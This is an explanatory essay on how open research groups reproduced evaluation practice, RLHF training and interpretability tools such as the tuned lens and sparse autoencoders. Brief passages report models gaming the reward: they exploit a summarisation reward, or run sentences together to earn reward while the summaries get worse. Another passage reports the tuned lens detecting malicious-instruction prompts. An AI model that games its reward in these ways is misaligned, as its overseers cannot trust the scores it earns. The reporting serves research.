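In the harness, a short text file usually defines each test. EleutherAI's *Task Configuration Reference* lists what the file can specify: the dataset and which part of it to use, a prompt template, the answers to compare, the number of solved examples, how to pick them, and the characters that separate them. The file can also specify the scoring rule and any steps for extracting an answer from text the model generates.

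Biderman and colleagues print the files for both ways of scoring MMLU. They differ in one line. To compare letters, the tester writes

`doc_to_choice: ["A", "B", "C", "D"]`

and to compare full answers,

`doc_to_choice: choices`

Each file can carry a version number, which contributors are supposed to raise when a change breaks compatibility with earlier results. A paper can then name the test and the version of the harness, so readers can run the same procedure. By 2024 this had become a common way of reporting results.

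To add a test, a contributor copies the code, writes a task file and asks the maintainers to include it. *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026) lists 26 first-time contributors to the version released that May, one of whom added a test of financial reasoning in Japanese. According to EleutherAI's *lm-eval*, the project's page on a Python package site, hundreds of papers have used the harness and dozens of organisations use it internally, including Nvidia and the language model company Cohere.

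### Why this was relational tacit knowledge

Most of what the harness contains was once relational tacit knowledge, which people could have written down but had not. In an appendix to the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI explained how to compare the probabilities of answers. Other researchers later made changes that became standard, but newcomers had no obvious place to learn about them. Biderman and colleagues compare the process to a game of telephone, in which each team rebuilds a test from the last team's incomplete description. They wrote their paper to codify this "tacit or folk knowledge".

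Sometimes they had to infer a procedure from its results. Of the methods they tried, only the letter method reproduced the published ARC scores for Mixtral and a large Llama model. They concluded that the models' developers had probably used letters, although they knew of no technical report that mentioned it.

The missing knowledge turned out to be easy to state. One line in a file answers a question that had puzzled experienced developers, and a stranger can copy it without meeting anyone who understands it. The laser builders also lacked a simple fact, that a lead had to be short, but they had to visit a laboratory to learn it because it existed only in the apparatus. When two programs give different scores, developers can compare the code line by line, including the lines nobody thought worth describing. For this kind of procedure, the claim that people must spend time together looks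 wrong, though Collins's scheme allows for such exceptions.

Choosing the line is harder. The maintainers first follow what most people who train large models agree on, then any clear official version, then the practice of people who mainly test models. If there is no agreement, they pick from the common versions themselves. Their reasons are partly political. Developers of large models are hard to persuade and often keep their models private, so everyone else has to copy their methods to make a fair comparison. To apply these rules, a maintainer must know what the field currently agrees on and whose practice counts. This knowledge is closer to Collins's collective tacit knowledge, and the task file records only the decision.

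### Reporting in 2026

Shared code helps only if people use it and report how they used it. In *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), EvalEval, a research coalition hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI, examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, test and scoring rule in those results, 96.5 per cent lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The missing settings were usually the maximum length of the model's reply and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token.

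That figure probably overstates the problem a little. Neither setting matters when a tester only compares probabilities, as in the tides example, because the model writes nothing. But many current tests ask models to write out an answer, partly because companies that sell access to their models often don't reveal the probabilities.

For 180 pairs of model and test that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers gave none of the basic settings and the outsiders gave about a sixth of them. For 98.2 per cent of all pairs, only one party had reported a result, so direct checks were rare. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 per cent threshold in about half of cases. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the threshold ignores random variation.

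The coalition's other project is a shared format for results. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) identifies 31 reporting formats in use and provides tools that convert results from the harness, HELM and the testing program Inspect AI. Its database keeps both of LLaMA's MMLU scores, 63.7 and 48.8, as valid records and shows how the settings differed, which people in 2023 had to learn from a blog post.

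Tests run with different settings can still produce matching scores. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares several programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science test, and finds that they use different prompts and default temperatures. Developers' published scores still matched those from independent runs.

A task file also leaves some details of a test unspecified. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026) argues that a score may depend on the computing environment as well as on the model, the prompt and the harness. The programs that run models can differ in how they split text into tokens and choose the next token, so two people using the same task file may get different results.

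### Running a test without understanding it

The harness makes it easy to produce a number and copy it into a paper without knowing what it means. For example, it prints a standard error beside each score by default. This estimates how much the score would change with a different sample of similar questions, but not how much a model's written answers would vary if someone reran the test.

Users can also miss plain mistakes. The May 2026 release fixed a template for the reading test RACE that had been leaving out the question. It also fixed code for GPQA that deleted bracketed text from the answers, including parts of mathematical expressions. Sutawika and colleagues do not say how many published scores these faults affected. Anyone who read a few RACE prompts could have noticed that the question was missing, and the harness can save prompts and replies for this kind of check. Biderman and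 colleagues advise people to read a small batch before running a whole test, but the harness does not require it.

Making the procedure public also let some developers train their models to suit the format of the Open LLM Leaderboard, down to the separators that particular versions of the harness used. This raised the models' scores without making them more capable. According to the software company Future AGI, Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in 2025.

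Even a test that everyone runs correctly may not measure anything useful. A model's multiple-choice scores based on probabilities can differ from its scores on written answers. Biderman and colleagues also cite studies of models that looked fairly unbiased on standard tests but showed strong biases in realistic uses, such as medicine. No setting in a task file can establish whether a test is worth running, because that depends on the world outside the test.

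Many practitioners trust a "vibes test", their own impression of a model after an hour's use, at least as much as the standard scores. Chatbot Arena, one attempt to turn such impressions into data, ranks models by which answers people prefer. Its order often differs from that of standard tests, so someone choosing a model still has to judge which ranking to believe.

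## Reproducing training from human feedback outside the laboratories

A language model that has only learned to predict text is awkward to use. Someone who types a question may get back a list of similar questions, because many web pages contain such lists. To address this, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, and described it in a paper in early 2022. As with GPT-3, outsiders could read about the method but could not get the weights.

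### How RLHF works

Engineers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model further on good answers written by people. RLHF then has three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. People repeat this many thousands of times.
2. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
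3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to raise the scores.

For a prompt x, a chosen answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the reward model r learns by minimising

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If the chosen answer scores two points higher than the rejected one, the reward model in effect gives an 88 per cent chance that people prefer it, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13.

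In the third step, the language model should maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y, π₀(y|x) is the probability before this step began, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from π₀. The average of the logarithm is called the KL divergence. The reward model is reliable only for text like the answers that people compared, so without the penalty the language model can drift towards strange text that happens to score well.

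OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this step. PPO limits each update by "clipping", which removes any benefit from raising or lowering a token's probability by more than about a fifth. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reports that a PPO training program typically has to hold three or four models in memory at once.

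### CarperAI's plan

In late 2021, Louis Castricato finished a project on learning from preferences in an EleutherAI channel. Castricato saw that nobody in open source was trying to build a model like InstructGPT, and in spring 2022 set up CarperAI to do it. CarperAI began as a laboratory within EleutherAI but soon ran independently, with backing from Stability AI. By early 2023 it had 13 full-time staff and more than 40 volunteers.

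In autumn 2022 CarperAI released trlX, a library for RLHF, and a week later it announced that it would train and release an open instruction-following model. Habib wrote in *Humanloop partners with Stability AI to build the first open-source InstructGPT* that the model would have 70 billion weights and that CarperAI would train it from scratch on Stability AI's supercomputer. At the 20 tokens per weight that DeepMind recommended, training it would have taken about ten times as much computation as training GPT-NeoX-20B. Humanloop and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, would help collect the human feedback. Scale AI had also recruited some of the people who labelled data for InstructGPT, so CarperAI had arranged to get part of OpenAI's expertise from the same supplier.

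CarperAI also started a public list of questions that OpenAI's paper left open. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, preserves the list. To stop InstructGPT from losing general ability, OpenAI had mixed some ordinary text prediction into the PPO stage and multiplied its effect by 27.8. The first question on the list is why OpenAI chose that number. Another is how much the supervised stage matters. CarperAI last updated the list on 8 November 2022, four weeks after creating it.

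The 70-billion-weight model seems never to have appeared. CarperAI's Hugging Face page lists 14 models, and none of the ten most recently updated fits the description. CarperAI last updated the other four by the end of 2022, within weeks of the announcement, which is too early for a model of that size. In April 2023, Stability AI described a much smaller model, StableVicuna, as the first large-scale open chatbot trained with RLHF. It could hardly have made that claim if the larger model existed.

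CarperAI does not appear to have explained this. A likely reason is that Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, and a group that could start from LLaMA's weights had much less reason to spend months training a model from scratch. StableVicuna, which has 13 billion weights, is a further-trained version of Vicuna, itself a fine-tuned LLaMA. Users therefore had to apply to Meta for LLaMA's weights before they could assemble StableVicuna.

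StableVicuna also relied on other people's data. Its reward model was trained on about 517,000 comparisons released by Anthropic, Stanford and the volunteer project OpenAssistant. For the supervised stage, the team combined OpenAssistant's conversations with about 490,000 examples whose answers were generated by OpenAI's models. One person, Duy Phung, trained StableVicuna.

### What trlX reproduced

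CarperAI had more success reproducing two older results: OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts and Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful assistant. Both companies had released their human preference data. In *trlX*, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train models with up to 20 billion weights on both tasks, then asked people to compare their outputs with those of supervised models of the same size. On summaries, people preferred the 6- and 20-billion-weight PPO models more than 70 per cent of the time. On helpfulness, they preferred the PPO models at least 60 per cent of the time at every size.

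Havrilla and colleagues describe these rates as comparable to those in the original work. For summaries, the comparison is loose because their figure measures wins against a supervised model's summaries, while the OpenAI figure they cite measures wins against summaries written by people. The library can handle models with 70 billion parameters, but the quality tests only go up to 20 billion.

The group also answered one of its own open questions by finding that skipping the supervised stage worked for the two largest models but not for the smaller ones. Skipping it also preserved more of the models' general ability. GPT-NeoX-20B's score on LAMBADA, the last-word test, fell from 72 per cent to 50.5 after supervised fine-tuning, but only to 61.8 when the group applied PPO directly. Running somebody else's script would not have produced this finding, so it is good evidence that the group had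 acquired some skill of its own.

Their paper is still an incomplete guide. The main text gives β as 0.005 for both tasks, while the table of settings in the appendix gives 0.01. In Weights & Biases' January 2023 tutorial, *Implementing RLHF*, a comment in the reward model's code describes training on the score of the last token only, but the code averages over every token from the point where the two summaries first differ. The reward still rose during training, so this detail may not matter much, but a newcomer would have no way of telling which details do.

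### Matching OpenAI's learning curves

Shengyi Huang took a stricter approach to reproduction. Huang had already helped compile *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), which points out that OpenAI had reorganised its public PPO code several times in ways that could change the results. Anyone reproducing PPO therefore had to decide which version to copy.

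In Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra describe their attempt to reproduce OpenAI's first RLHF program for language models. That program, from 2019, trained GPT-2 to continue a passage in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. The original code was hard to run because it worked only on a machine with eight larger-memory V100 chips, which only one cloud company rented out, and because some of OpenAI's data had been lost or corrupted.

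Then they rewrote the program in PyTorch, the library that most researchers now use, and compared the two versions number by number. Some of the details they found are easy to miss. OpenAI's program kept generating text after the model had produced an end marker, and it gave a fixed score of −1 to any passage without a full stop between the 16th and 24th tokens. It also divided the model's raw outputs by the sampling temperature before calculating probabilities. When the team left this step out in an informal test, the model drifted too fast and performed worse.

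### The Adam optimiser

The most surprising difference was in Adam, the standard algorithm for adjusting weights. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the suggested change, and a running average v of its square. It also adds a small constant ε to avoid dividing by almost nothing. TensorFlow, which OpenAI used in 2019, and PyTorch add it at different points. Apart from a factor that both versions share, the steps are

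TensorFlow: m / (√v + ε)

PyTorch: m / (√v + ε√(1 − β₂ᵗ))

where t counts the steps and β₂ is usually 0.999. At the first step, the square root is about 0.03, so PyTorch's constant is in effect some thirty times smaller than TensorFlow's. After a thousand steps it has reached 80 per cent of TensorFlow's. Until then, PyTorch takes larger steps wherever the gradients are small, even if the user types the same ε into both.

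To check that this mattered, the team recorded the prompts, answers and rewards from OpenAI's program and gave them to three versions of Adam. These are the figures from the start of training:

| Measure | OpenAI's code, TensorFlow Adam | PyTorch Adam | TensorFlow's formula, rewritten in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL divergence | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of updates clipped | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
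| Largest rise in a token's probability | 1.23 times | 1.81 times | 1.25 times |

The last column is convincing because changing the formula alone removed nearly all of the difference. With this change and the other details in place, the learning curves were almost identical to OpenAI's.

It is less clear whether the difference makes the finished model worse. The smallest GPT-2 performed about equally well with either formula, while the largest drifted much further with PyTorch's. The team's 2024 paper lists 25 details that matter for RLHF but does not include this one. Finding the difference was necessary to match OpenAI's curves but may not have been necessary to train a good model.

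### Reproducing the summaries

In 2023 the team gave up on summarisation, the harder task. A run took almost four days and cost about $3,000, and the model learned to exploit the reward without summarising in the way OpenAI had reported.

Huang and colleagues reproduced training from human feedback in 2024, using OpenAI's 2020 summarisation data and three of EleutherAI's Pythia models. They ran everything with four random seeds and a single learning rate. GPT-3.5, used as the judge, rated the summaries of their best 6.9-billion-weight model above human-written ones almost 80 per cent of the time. Their 2.8- and 6.9-billion-weight models both outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-weight model.

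The stronger evidence that the researchers matched OpenAI's skill is that quality improved with model size at each stage, as it had for OpenAI. Beating a model half the size or less does not show this by itself. The judge tended to favour longer summaries, but the PPO models still beat the supervised ones when the researchers compared summaries of similar length.

Two runs of the 1-billion-weight model failed, although they earned more reward than the others and would have looked best to a researcher watching only the reward. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20 per cent of the time. The models had learned to run whole sentences together without spaces.

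One of the 25 details concerns padding, the filler that makes all the texts in a batch equally long. Many programmers use the end marker as filler. The training program ignores filler, so it also ignores the real end markers, and the model never learns to produce one and may keep writing after the summary is finished. CarperAI's tutorial also uses the end marker as filler in its reward model.

Even with OpenAI's code, Huang and colleagues had to guess some details. OpenAI had trained on a million prompts, but the dataset held only 116,722, so they inferred that OpenAI had gone through the data repeatedly. They also found that OpenAI's paper wrongly omitted a square root that the code included.

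### Why it took so long

About three and a half years passed between OpenAI's summarisation paper and this reproduction. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to the many subtle details involved, the difficulty of judging long answers, and the time each run takes. They chose summaries partly because bad ones are easy to recognise.

The cost of human data cannot explain the delay for summaries, because OpenAI had published its comparisons. It explains more of the delay for chatbots, since StableVicuna appeared soon after several groups released suitable data, and Stability AI credited those releases. Computing power probably mattered a lot for CarperAI's 70-billion-parameter model, but much less for the reproductions, which started from models that were already trained. Even so, each run cost $3,000, so few volunteers could afford many mistakes.

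That leaves the details and the skill of finding them, which are hard to separate. Most of the details were in public code, so they were relational tacit knowledge that had already been written down, but in a form few people could read. Huang's team succeeded because they knew what to measure when two programs gave different results. They appear to have learned what they needed to know about OpenAI's method from its code and papers, without working alongside the people who wrote them. This counts against the claim that such skill passes only between people in the same place. But Huang was already a PPO specialist, and Hugging Face supplied the chips, so the case is weak evidence about whether a beginner on a chat server could have done the same.

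### Going round PPO

Stability AI wrote in 2023 that most open chatbots had skipped RLHF because of its complexity. CarperAI also offered a simpler method, ILQL, which learns from a fixed set of answers labelled +1 or −1 and needs no reward model. It did slightly worse than PPO on summaries but cost a fraction as much.

The method that caught on was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers at Stanford published in 2023. It relies on the fact that the RLHF objective has a known solution: the best possible model multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results. Turned round, this gives the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

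r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a term that depends only on x

The last term is the same for two answers to one prompt, so it cancels when they are compared. Putting this reward into the loss for the reward model gives a loss for the language model itself:

−log σ(β log[π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)])

Developers can therefore train directly on the comparisons, without using a reward model or generating text. Most of Huang's details about PPO do not apply to this method.

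Huang and colleagues found that DPO was worse than an ordinary reward model at predicting which of two unseen summaries people would prefer, at all three model sizes and with all four seeds. One reason they suggest is that DPO can represent a strong preference only by changing its probabilities drastically. With their β of 0.05, a two-point difference in reward requires the odds between two summaries to change by a factor of e⁴⁰. Spread over 30 tokens, that is a factor of nearly four per token.

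DPO was good enough for several well-known open models, including Hugging Face's Zephyr and a 70-billion-parameter Tülu model. Their developers got much of the benefit of RLHF without learning to run PPO. Some specialists did learn to run it, and part of what they know is now taught online. *Lecture 4* of the RLHF Book's course covers how to debug PPO, what to monitor during a run and how to avoid numerical problems. By June 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms, nobody had updated CarperAI's library, trlX, for more than two years.

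### Reasoning models and Open-R1

Reinforcement learning became important again in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek published the weights and a paper but not the training data or code. Within days, Hugging Face started Open-R1 to rebuild the missing parts in public.

R1's training avoided two of the obstacles that had delayed CarperAI. For mathematics and programming, a program can check the answer, so nobody has to collect human comparisons. DeepSeek also replaced PPO with a simpler algorithm, GRPO, which needs no separate model to predict rewards. It generates several answers to each problem and compares each score with the group's average:

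advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If one answer in four is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The algorithm then makes the right answer more likely.

Open-R1 planned to reproduce R1 in three stages and announced in May 2025 that it had finished the first. It had published 350,000 worked solutions written by R1 and used them to train a 7-billion-weight model that performed about as well as the one DeepSeek had made in the same way. This reproduced DeepSeek's smaller models, but, like StableVicuna, the new model learned from the output of the system being reproduced. The harder stages were to produce such reasoning by reinforcement learning alone and then to repeat DeepSeek's full training sequence. R1 has 671 billion weights, and Open-R1 had not trained a model close to that size.

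## Interpretability worked out in the open: Pythia, the tuned lens and sparse autoencoders

Collins and colleagues would expect an online group to find interpretability research harder than training models, because interpretability researchers don't have published results to aim for, as people who tried to rebuild GPT-3, InstructGPT or R1 did.

### Pythia

Developers who release a language model usually release only the finished weights. Researchers can use these to test what the model does, but not to find out when it learned to do it. With checkpoints from throughout training, they can run the same test on each one and see when the result changes.

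In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built a family of models for this kind of work. They trained eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, on the Pile, then again on a copy without near-duplicate documents. They saved 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 models, or 2,464 in total. Each model has one checkpoint from before training began, ten from the first 512 steps and one from every 1,000 steps. Of the earlier model families they looked at, GPT-Neo came closest, with at least 30 checkpoints per model.

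Within each set of eight, the models saw the same text in the same order, and the team released a tool that rebuilds the batch for any training step. If a model's behaviour changes between two neighbouring checkpoints, a researcher can look up the 2.1 billion tokens it trained on between them.

The team used this to ask whether a model is more likely to memorise a passage that comes early or late in training. Position made no difference, so a developer can't make a model less likely to memorise a sensitive passage by moving it. The team also went back to late checkpoints and repeated the last 7 or 21 per cent of training with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, which reduced gender bias on a test designed to measure it. In a third experiment, they checked whether models answered questions more accurately when the relevant terms appeared more often in the training data. This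 correlation appeared only after step 65,000, 45 per cent of the way through, and mostly in models with at least 2.8 billion weights. With only the finished weights, the team could have found the correlation but not when it began.

Members had clearly learned from GPT-NeoX-20B's trouble with checkpoint storage. They also trained their smaller models with batches four to eight times the usual size and had no trouble, although engineers generally believed that small models need small batches. The finished models performed about as well as Meta's OPT models of the same size.

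Some of the contributors were new. Hailey Schoelkopf, the paper's joint first author with Biderman, met EleutherAI's members in 2022 through BigScience. Mohammad Aflah Khan, the newcomer who had seen a tweet about Pythia, was then at a university in Delhi and became one of the paper's 13 authors.

Other researchers used the models for quite different purposes, as Huang and colleagues did in their work on summaries. The models also became a standard test bed for new interpretability tools.

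### The logit lens and its correction

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, the residual stream, and every layer adds an update to it. After the last layer, the model normalises the list with a layer norm (LN) and multiplies it by a matrix W, which gives a score, or logit, for every possible next token. If h is the list part-way through the model, the final scores are

LN(h + all later updates) · W

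In 2020 a blogger known as nostalgebraist tried leaving out the later updates:

LN(h) · W

The logit lens gives the prediction a model would make if it stopped at a given layer. In GPT-2, these early predictions move fairly steadily towards the final one.

The logit lens worked badly on several later models, including EleutherAI's own. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) report in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that it gave no sensible predictions before layer 21 of the larger GPT-Neo. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and a small OPT model, its top prediction was often just the last token the model had read. The lens also favoured some tokens over others, a bias of 4 or 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo. By the same measure, the final predictions of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model differ from those of the largest by only 0.0068 bits.

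One cause is that later layers may add roughly the same amount to some number every time, and the logit lens leaves this out. Another is that different layers may represent the same information in different directions. The tuned lens corrects for both by learning a matrix A and a list of constants b for each layer:

LN(Ah + b) · W

The constants approximate the average missing update, and the matrix translates from one layer's representation to the last layer's. Belrose and colleagues train both to match the model's final prediction rather than the correct answer, so that the lens does not learn information the model lacks. Training a full set takes less than an hour on eight A40 chips.

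The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models. It also seems to pick up information that the model uses. When the researchers erased directions from one layer of a Pythia model, the erasures that most affected the lens also tended to affect the model most, with a rank correlation of 0.89. They also used 143 checkpoints of the largest Pythia model to show that questions it took longer to learn tended to need more layers to answer. This relation was stronger with the tuned lens than with the logit lens on eight of eleven tests.

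The practical value of the tuned lens was less clear. The researchers used it to detect prompts containing a malicious instruction, and it was nearly perfect on five of nine tasks. But an existing method that uses a single layer did about as well, and the tuned lens beat it on only one task.

### How a newcomer finished the tuned lens

According to EleutherAI, Igor Ostrovsky, nostalgebraist and Biderman developed the first version of the tuned lens early in 2022. Ostrovsky then started a company, the others were busy, and the project stalled. Nora Belrose joined the server after a friend told her about research in the channel Biderman had opened for Pythia. She took on the work of finishing the tuned lens, and the paper came out in March 2023 with her as lead author.

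Belrose could do more than repeat the original work. The paper includes a new way to find the directions that matter most to a model, probably one of the projects that EleutherAI describes as growing out of her work. Many of the tests use Pythia models, which EleutherAI had not released when the original project stalled.

The case is a weaker test of the public record because all three originators were available to Belrose. Ostrovsky and Biderman are co-authors, and the acknowledgements credit discussions with nostalgebraist that led to the paper. It is unclear how much Belrose learned from old messages and how much by asking. She was new to the channel but probably not to research, because the paper also lists her at FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation.

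The open channel mattered because her friend could learn about the project from people working on it in public, and she could join without applying for a job. She has also said that she could not have done her work without EleutherAI's computing power and volunteers.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

Interpretability researchers would like each neuron, one of the numbers inside a feed-forward layer, to stand for one thing, but many stand for several. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

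The usual explanation is superposition. A model may represent more features, such as "this text is in Korean", than it has neurons by giving each feature its own mixture of neurons, or direction. Recovering the features from the neurons is then a problem with more unknowns than equations. Robert Huben writes in his introduction for beginners, *Explaining Taking Features Out of Superposition*, that it may still be solvable if only a few features are active at once.

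A sparse autoencoder is a small network that searches for these directions. It turns the model's activity x into a list of coefficients, one for each feature in its "dictionary", then adds up the features in those amounts to get a reconstruction x̂. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained theirs to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ|cᵢ|

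The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the sizes of the coefficients cᵢ, and α sets its strength.

For example, suppose that x is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains three features, f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (0, 1) and f₃ = (0.6, 0.8). With α = 0.1, the autoencoder could reconstruct x in several ways:

| Coefficients | Reconstruction | Error | Penalty | Total loss |
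|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of f₁ and 4 of f₂ | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 of f₃ | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4.95 of f₃ | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |
| None | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |

Using one feature incurs a smaller penalty than using two, so training favours sparse explanations. The penalty also makes the loss lowest when the coefficient is slightly below its true value of 5, a known side effect called shrinkage.

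### From Conjecture's report to an open replication

In 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at Conjecture, showed in an interim report that a sparse autoencoder could recover known features from artificial data, but it worked poorly on a real language model. They published the method, but the code was proprietary.

By mid-2023, Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs had repeated the experiments on artificial data and published code that anyone could use. In their post, *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, they thank Sharkey for answering questions and mention that Trenton Bricken at Anthropic had replicated the work separately.

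A couple of weeks later they repeated Conjecture's experiments on tiny transformers, which they had trained themselves in about nine hours on four graphics cards. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* explains a strange pattern of diagonal lines in the original charts. The Conjecture team had divided the sparsity penalty by the number of features in the dictionary. Doubling the dictionary therefore halved the penalty on each feature, so the best penalty coefficient, α, changed with dictionary size. Once the replicators removed the division, which someone copying the recipe without understanding it would have kept, one value of α worked for a wide range of sizes.

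In the post, the team invites readers to follow the project and contribute on "our EleutherAI thread". The team also asks for a few thousand dollars to measure how interpretable the features were, at about 20 cents a query. OpenAI later donated credits for this, and the results went into the paper by Cunningham and colleagues that September.

EleutherAI contributed a good deal to that paper. Three of its five authors, Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and Riggs, list the group as an affiliation, and CoreWeave provided computing power through it. Belrose discussed the experiments with them, and Biderman, Leo Gao and Curtis Huebner commented on drafts. Riggs had also worked on the tuned lens, under the name Logan Smith.

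But much of the support came from elsewhere. Sharkey, whose report had started the work, became a co-author. Riggs and Huben had grants from outside funders, and Cunningham credited a great deal of help to MATS, a mentoring programme whose participants often work in the same place. The researchers posted their progress on LessWrong and their code on GitHub. The server was probably a meeting point and a source of chips and advice, but the acknowledgements do not show what people settled in the thread and what they settled on calls or in person.

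### Anthropic's parallel project

Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October 2023, a few weeks after the open paper.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model studied | Pythia models with 70 and 410 million weights | A one-layer model trained for the purpose |
| Part of the model | Mainly the residual stream | 512 neurons in the feed-forward layer |
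| Examples of activity used in training | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Features for each number in the input | 0.5 to 8 | 1 to 256 |
| Features that stopped activating | Left alone | Restarted during training |

In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, Huben estimates that Anthropic's model had only about 200,000 weights, compared with 19 million and 300 million for the two Pythia models the open group studied. These counts leave out the weights that convert tokens to numbers and back. The open group trained its autoencoders on far less data than Anthropic did, however, and a single run took less than an hour on one chip.

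Neither group simply followed the other. An earlier Anthropic paper on superposition prompted Conjecture's work, and Bricken and colleagues credit Sharkey's team with focusing on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still trying several approaches. They also thank Cunningham, Ewart, Riggs and Huben for detailed comments. The open group published slightly earlier, but Anthropic had been experimenting with the method for months and had the resources to test it at a larger scale.

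### How the craft became public

A short program is enough to train an autoencoder, but getting useful features out of it took know-how that nobody had in 2022. Much of that know-how was about dead features, which never activate, so training never corrects them. When Cunningham and colleagues trained on feed-forward layers using a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, sometimes fewer than half the features were active enough to study.

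Bricken and colleagues restarted dead features at four points during training, aiming each one at an example the autoencoder reconstructed badly. They described the procedure in an appendix of advice, along with tips such as not training on the same data twice. They listed their changes to the standard design in rough order of importance and admitted that the evidence for them was partly intuition and anecdote. By writing this advice down, they made relational tacit knowledge explicit.

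Publishing the work started an exchange. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, replicated it on another one-layer model and released code, trained autoencoders and a tutorial. Nanda's *Open Source Replication and Commentary* reports that more than half of the features activated less than once in 10,000 tokens. Almost all of these responded to the same direction, which did not change when training started from different random numbers, and Nanda could not explain why.

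That February, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) proposed that the sparsity penalty had pushed these features' weights onto the same few weakly active neurons, which turned the features off before they learned anything useful. Nanda, an outsider, had found a clue in the laboratory's method that the laboratory then explained, all in published notes. He had co-written earlier papers with Anthropic's researchers, however, so this was not an exchange between strangers.

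Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes as they would "a colleague sharing some thoughts" at a lab meeting. The notes include details that papers usually omit. The February note, for example, discussed "ghost grads", a way of giving dead features an artificial training signal. A bug had applied it to every feature at the start of training, and fixing the bug made the results worse. Anthropic had changed its view of the technique by the following month, so anyone who read only the February note would have been out of date.

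Setting the penalty also takes judgement. If it is too weak, many features are active at once and are hard to interpret, while a penalty that is too strong loses information and leaves some features permanently inactive. Cunningham and colleagues found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no point that was obviously best. Anthropic tried a different penalty to reduce shrinkage. It improved both sparsity and accuracy, but the features became much harder to interpret, which those two measurements did not show. The team gave up on it after considerable effort.

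Others used the advice. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* credits Anthropic and community members with tips, including ghost grads, that made training faster. People also moved between groups. Cunningham, for example, co-wrote a guide to training techniques in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025).

### Judging whether a feature is real

Written advice helped less with deciding whether a feature meant anything. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number they could use to judge this but did not find one. They wrote that they were "wandering in the dark" to some extent. They relied on several indirect measures and on reading examples, and some features that made no sense at first turned out to have a clear meaning. For one test, a researcher scored features by hand on a 14-point scale.

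Cunningham and colleagues automated the judgement with a method from OpenAI. GPT-4 read examples of text that activated a feature and described what they had in common. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to other text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. Among the first five features in one layer, one for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55. Another, described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, so the description failed to predict its responses. On average, the features scored much better than the alternatives in early layers, but hardly better in the last layer.

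Changing a feature and watching the output is a stricter test. For example, when the team switched off a feature for apostrophes, the model became less likely to predict an "s" next. But an edit can work even when the explanation behind it is wrong. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a case in which an edit changed a model's answer through a pathway the model did not normally use.

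### The doubts of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* reported that autoencoders found similarly interpretable features in trained transformers and in transformers with random weights. Because a model with random weights has learned nothing, a good interpretability score is poor evidence that a trained model's features reflect something it learned. The result does not prove that those features are meaningless.

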